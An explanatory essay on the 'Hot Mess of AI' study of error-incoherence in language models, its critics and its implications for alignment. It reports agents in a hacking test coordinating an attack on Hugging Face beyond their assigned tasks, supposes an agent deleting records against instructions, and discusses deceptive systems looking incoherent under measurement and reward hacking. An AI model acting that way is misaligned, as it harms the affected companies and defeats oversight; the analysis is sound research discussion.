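The first scales have an error-incoherence of 0 and the second have 1. A language model scores 0 if it makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers are scattered but right on average. The score describes the kind of error a model makes, not the amount of error.

To calculate the bias, one needs a target to compare the answers with. Hägele and colleagues therefore chose tasks with definite targets.

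| Task | Target |
|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU, two multiple-choice exams | The correct answer |
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems | Code that passes every test |
| Questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected | The answer that the question's writers count as aligned |
| An artificial task of finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface | The lowest point |

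For the first three tasks, they collected at least 30 attempts at each question. In the exams, they put ten different sets of sample questions before each real question and took three answers with each set. They collected 100 answers per question from one model and confirmed that averages across a whole exam stabilize at about 30 answers per question, although the figures for individual questions may not.

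Hägele and colleagues mainly tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. They did the research in the summer of 2025, so their results describe an earlier generation of models.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest result is that, on every task, the models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because hard questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, separating those in which a model reasoned for longer than its median for that question from those in which it reasoned for less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were much more incoherent. The same happened on SWE-bench when they compared attempts with more and fewer actions.

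By contrast, when Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger budget for reasoning, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget may give models more opportunity to notice and correct their mistakes.

The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters had spent on them. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than smaller ones' on the questions that took the least time, but more incoherent on those that took the most. A model's errors can be more incoherent even if its total error is lower, because incoherence is the share of error due to variance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has a squared bias of 0.6 and a variance of 0.4, and a large one has 0.2 of each. The large model's total error is 0.4 rather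 than 1.0, but variance accounts for 50% of it rather than 40%.

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critic writing as RobertM complains that the paper's abstract emphasises the cases where larger models were more incoherent. He says that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. For example, Google's Gemma3 models (1 to 27 billion parameters) became more coherent with size on four of the five groups of questions in one exam and slightly less coherent only on the hardest. But the abstract also says that the effect of size depends on the experiment, and its conclusion that size alone seems unlikely to eliminate incoherence is fairly modest.

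In the artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. The larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but as model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

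"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to pursue. In its example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### One set of answers, two verdicts

The language model that manages the steel shows how much this kind of conclusion depends on the target. Suppose the model chooses a bridge (A) 80% of the time, a hospital (B) 20% of the time, and paperclips (C) never. These figures don't come from the study.

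We can write each choice as three numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. The model's average choice is then (0.8, 0.2, 0). The variance of choices written this way is the probability that two separate choices differ, which is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. We can calculate this without saying what the model should have chosen.

The bias is different. A human who wants the bridge has the target (1, 0, 0), so she finds a squared bias of

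(1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² + 0² = 0.08.

A paperclip maximiser has the target (0, 0, 1), and finds

(0 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² + (1 − 0)² = 1.68.

| What the evaluator wants | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge (A) | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 80% |
| Hospital (B) | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 | 20% |
| Paperclips (C) | 1.68 | 0.32 | 2.00 | 16% |

The human concludes that the model basically has the right goal but is unreliable, while the maximiser concludes that it has the wrong goal and pursues it a little erratically. Both use the same record of choices, and both have done the arithmetic correctly. They can measure the model's inconsistency without a target, but they need one to say whether inconsistency accounts for most of its error. An evaluator who wants something the model never chooses will always attribute less than 50% of the error to inconsistency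 in a case like this, because the total error is 2 and the variance can't reach 1.

Averaging several answers would reduce the error much more by the human's standard than by the maximiser's. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and found that averaging them in groups reduced the variance in proportion to the size of the group, without affecting the bias. If we averaged 32 of the steel manager's choices, the variance would fall from 0.32 to 0.01. The total error would fall from 0.40 to 0.09 by the human's standard, but only from 2.00 to 1.69 by the maximiser's. Hägele and colleagues also point out that averaging is hard to use outside an exam because many actions are irreversible. For example, averaging the manager's choices would not help after the steel had been built into a bridge.

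Even the variance depends on which choices count as the same. If bridges and hospitals both count simply as public works, the model chose public works every time and its choices had no variance. In a multiple-choice exam, answers count as the same when they pick the same option, but ordinary writing has no fixed options. When Hägele and colleagues asked models open-ended questions about safety, there was no target answer, so the researchers measured only the variance. They used software that turns each answer into a point, with similar answers close together, so the measured variance depended partly on which answers the software treated as similar.

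This is not a serious problem for the science exam results, because a human and a maximiser could agree on the right answer to a chemistry question and would then calculate the same bias. It matters much more for the safety questions. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected in almost every sample, although Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest. Evaluators with different values can agree that the model is inconsistent. But to measure how much of this is bias, they have to decide what an AI ought to want when people disconnect it, and they might choose different answers as the target.

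### What "incoherence" leaves out

RobertM's main complaint is that "incoherence" has a narrower meaning in the study than in ordinary English. If a model's error consists of a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001, its error-incoherence is 99.9%, even though it hardly ever makes a mistake. RobertM asks why that score should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue a harmful goal. At the other extreme, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

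The measure also differs from the consistency that a money pump tests. A trader who always makes the same three circular swaps has no variance, even though she pays three dollars each time to get her own painting back. Someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee and tosses a coin every morning has high variance, but there is nothing wrong with her preferences.

Sometimes an agent does best by being unpredictable. In rock, paper, scissors, the safest strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability. A commenter on RobertM's post points out that someone playing such a game perfectly would seem very incoherent by the study's definition. A novelist asking a model for plots might also want different suggestions each time.

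The study's authors replied under the post and accepted that the word had caused confusion. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and said that they had not studied other kinds of coherence that matter for alignment, such as how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within one attempt are related. An agent could have high error-incoherence and still act purposefully if it chose a different wrong goal on each attempt and pursued it very efficiently until the attempt ended.

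They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, and promised revisions. *The Hot Mess of AI* now uses the term "error-incoherence", but its abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, still uses "incoherence". In their online summary, they originally called the results "evidence" that failures may look like industrial accidents, and now call them "a piece of evidence".

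### Other explanations for the same errors

The experiments would still be open to interpretation under a different name. Comparing short and long attempts at the same question was meant to rule out difficulty as the explanation, but it may not rule out another feature of the question. Suppose that a short argument can make only one answer to a physics question look plausible, while a longer argument can do so for any of three answers. The longer attempts would then contain a wider variety of answers, whoever was answering. That variety would come from the question rather than from language models becoming less consistent as they reason for longer. Hägele and colleagues don't claim to have found the mechanism, so their observation can stand even if this explanation is right, but it would then be weaker evidence about how AI systems will fail.

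A single percentage can also hide several kinds of failure. Suppose a company tells an AI agent not to delete customers' records, and hours later the agent deletes them. It may have lost track of the instruction during a long task. Or it may have remembered the instruction and either failed to check which records it was deleting, or known whose they were and deleted them anyway. The company could investigate by running the task again, repeating the instruction just before the deletion, and giving the agent a chance to check whose records they are. If the agent still deleted them, a fault in its values would be a more likely explanation. Any of these failures could happen on some attempts and not others, and so add to the variance, but they need different remedies.

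The artificial task raises a similar difficulty. RobertM argues that the smallest models missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the right path, not because they were inclined to go somewhere else. Either would count as bias, but only an inclination to go somewhere else resembles having the wrong goal. One reader replied that the larger models' bias still fell faster than their variance, which is some evidence that models learn the right target before they become good at reaching it.

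The same reader defended the study in more general terms. People who fear misaligned AI often expect a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good intentions do. Such a system would usually fail consistently, because it would know which action best served its wrong goal and would seldom have a reason to choose at random. A system confused by new situations would be more likely to fail differently from one attempt to the next. High variance is therefore some evidence of confusion, though the reader thought a well-calibrated summary would call it "extremely weak" evidence about much more capable AI. RobertM answered that a deceptive system could look incoherent but friendly while researchers were measuring it.

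The defence seems right about which way the evidence points, but exams are a poor source of that evidence. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to give wrong answers on a chemistry exam. If it made only a few random slips, its error-incoherence would be close to 100%, and its goal of making paperclips would not affect the result. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs well-defined targets and so reveals little about open-ended or hidden goals.

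### Misaligned minds and irrational minds

The view that alignment is about avoiding misaligned minds rather than irrational ones holds for the paperclip maximiser, because better reasoning would only help it make more paperclips.

Actual AI systems have also done harm purposefully. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a report published by METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents coordinated their work towards a shared aim, which one would hardly expect of agents with no consistent goal. The investigators compared the agents' conduct with the tasks OpenAI had assigned, and found that agents had joined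 the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of those tasks. One incident can't show how common such failures are, but it shows that inconsistency won't always prevent them.

The word "rather" is less helpful, because a mind can have both faults. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the difference between what a model does on average and what its training rewarded, and the difference between what its training rewarded and what people intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their own tasks. But they worry that it will dominate where people have specified the training goal badly, because they expect the variance and the first part of the bias to shrink towards zero as models become more capable.

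Suppose a dental practice wants 30-minute appointments but mistakenly trains its booking system to aim for 20. An early version of the system books appointments that average 22 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5. A later, more capable version averages exactly 20, with a standard deviation of 1. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the total errors are as follows.

| System | Error against the 20 minutes it was trained for | Error against the 30 minutes the dentists want |
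|---|---|---|
| Early version | 2² + 5² = 29 | 8² + 5² = 89 |
| Later version | 0² + 1² = 1 | 10² + 1² = 101 |

The early version has both faults, since it aims at the wrong length and is unreliable. The later version is a great improvement by the standard of its training but slightly worse by the dentists' standard, because the early version tended to overshoot its target, which happened to bring it closer to what the dentists wanted. Error-incoherence by the dentists' standard fell from 28% in the early version to 1% in the later one, so the later version looks much less like a hot mess and much more like a system with the wrong goal.

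Greater competence removes the errors that keep an agent from getting what it aims for. It doesn't by itself change that aim, and people who want something else may lose some accidental protection that the errors gave them. But if the booking system wanted to give the dentists whatever they wanted, and had merely misread their wishes, a more capable version might realise that they wanted 30 minutes. The fault would then have been a false belief about how to serve the dentists, not the system's values.

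Developers have a strong commercial reason to remove inconsistency, whether or not they care about alignment or correct wrong goals. An agent that loses track of what it is doing can't finish a long programming task, so it will sell badly. Developers also have a reason to correct goals that customers complain about, but customers may not notice a wrong goal that rarely makes a difference, or the customers it harms may not be the ones who pay.

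This gives some support to the view that alignment research should concentrate on goals, and Hägele and colleagues partly share that view. They argue that if capable AI is more likely to be a hot mess than to consistently pursue a goal of its own, researchers should worry relatively more about errors in the goals people train it to pursue. They also mention reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't want. This is still a worry about wrong goals, though the goals come from the people who set up the training.

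An irrational mind can be dangerous even if no one makes it more competent. A distracted system in charge of a power plant could kill people while having exactly the goals its operators wanted. The operators would also have to diagnose the fault correctly to fix it, since changing the system's goals wouldn't stop it from getting distracted, and making it more attentive wouldn't help if its goal was to cause a meltdown.

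The dentists can find out how reliable their booking system is without deciding how long an appointment should last. But they have to settle on a length before they can say whether its main fault is unreliability or the wrong goal. They want 30 minutes, but a nervous patient might want 40, and an accountant who thought 20 was right would see nothing wrong with the later version.
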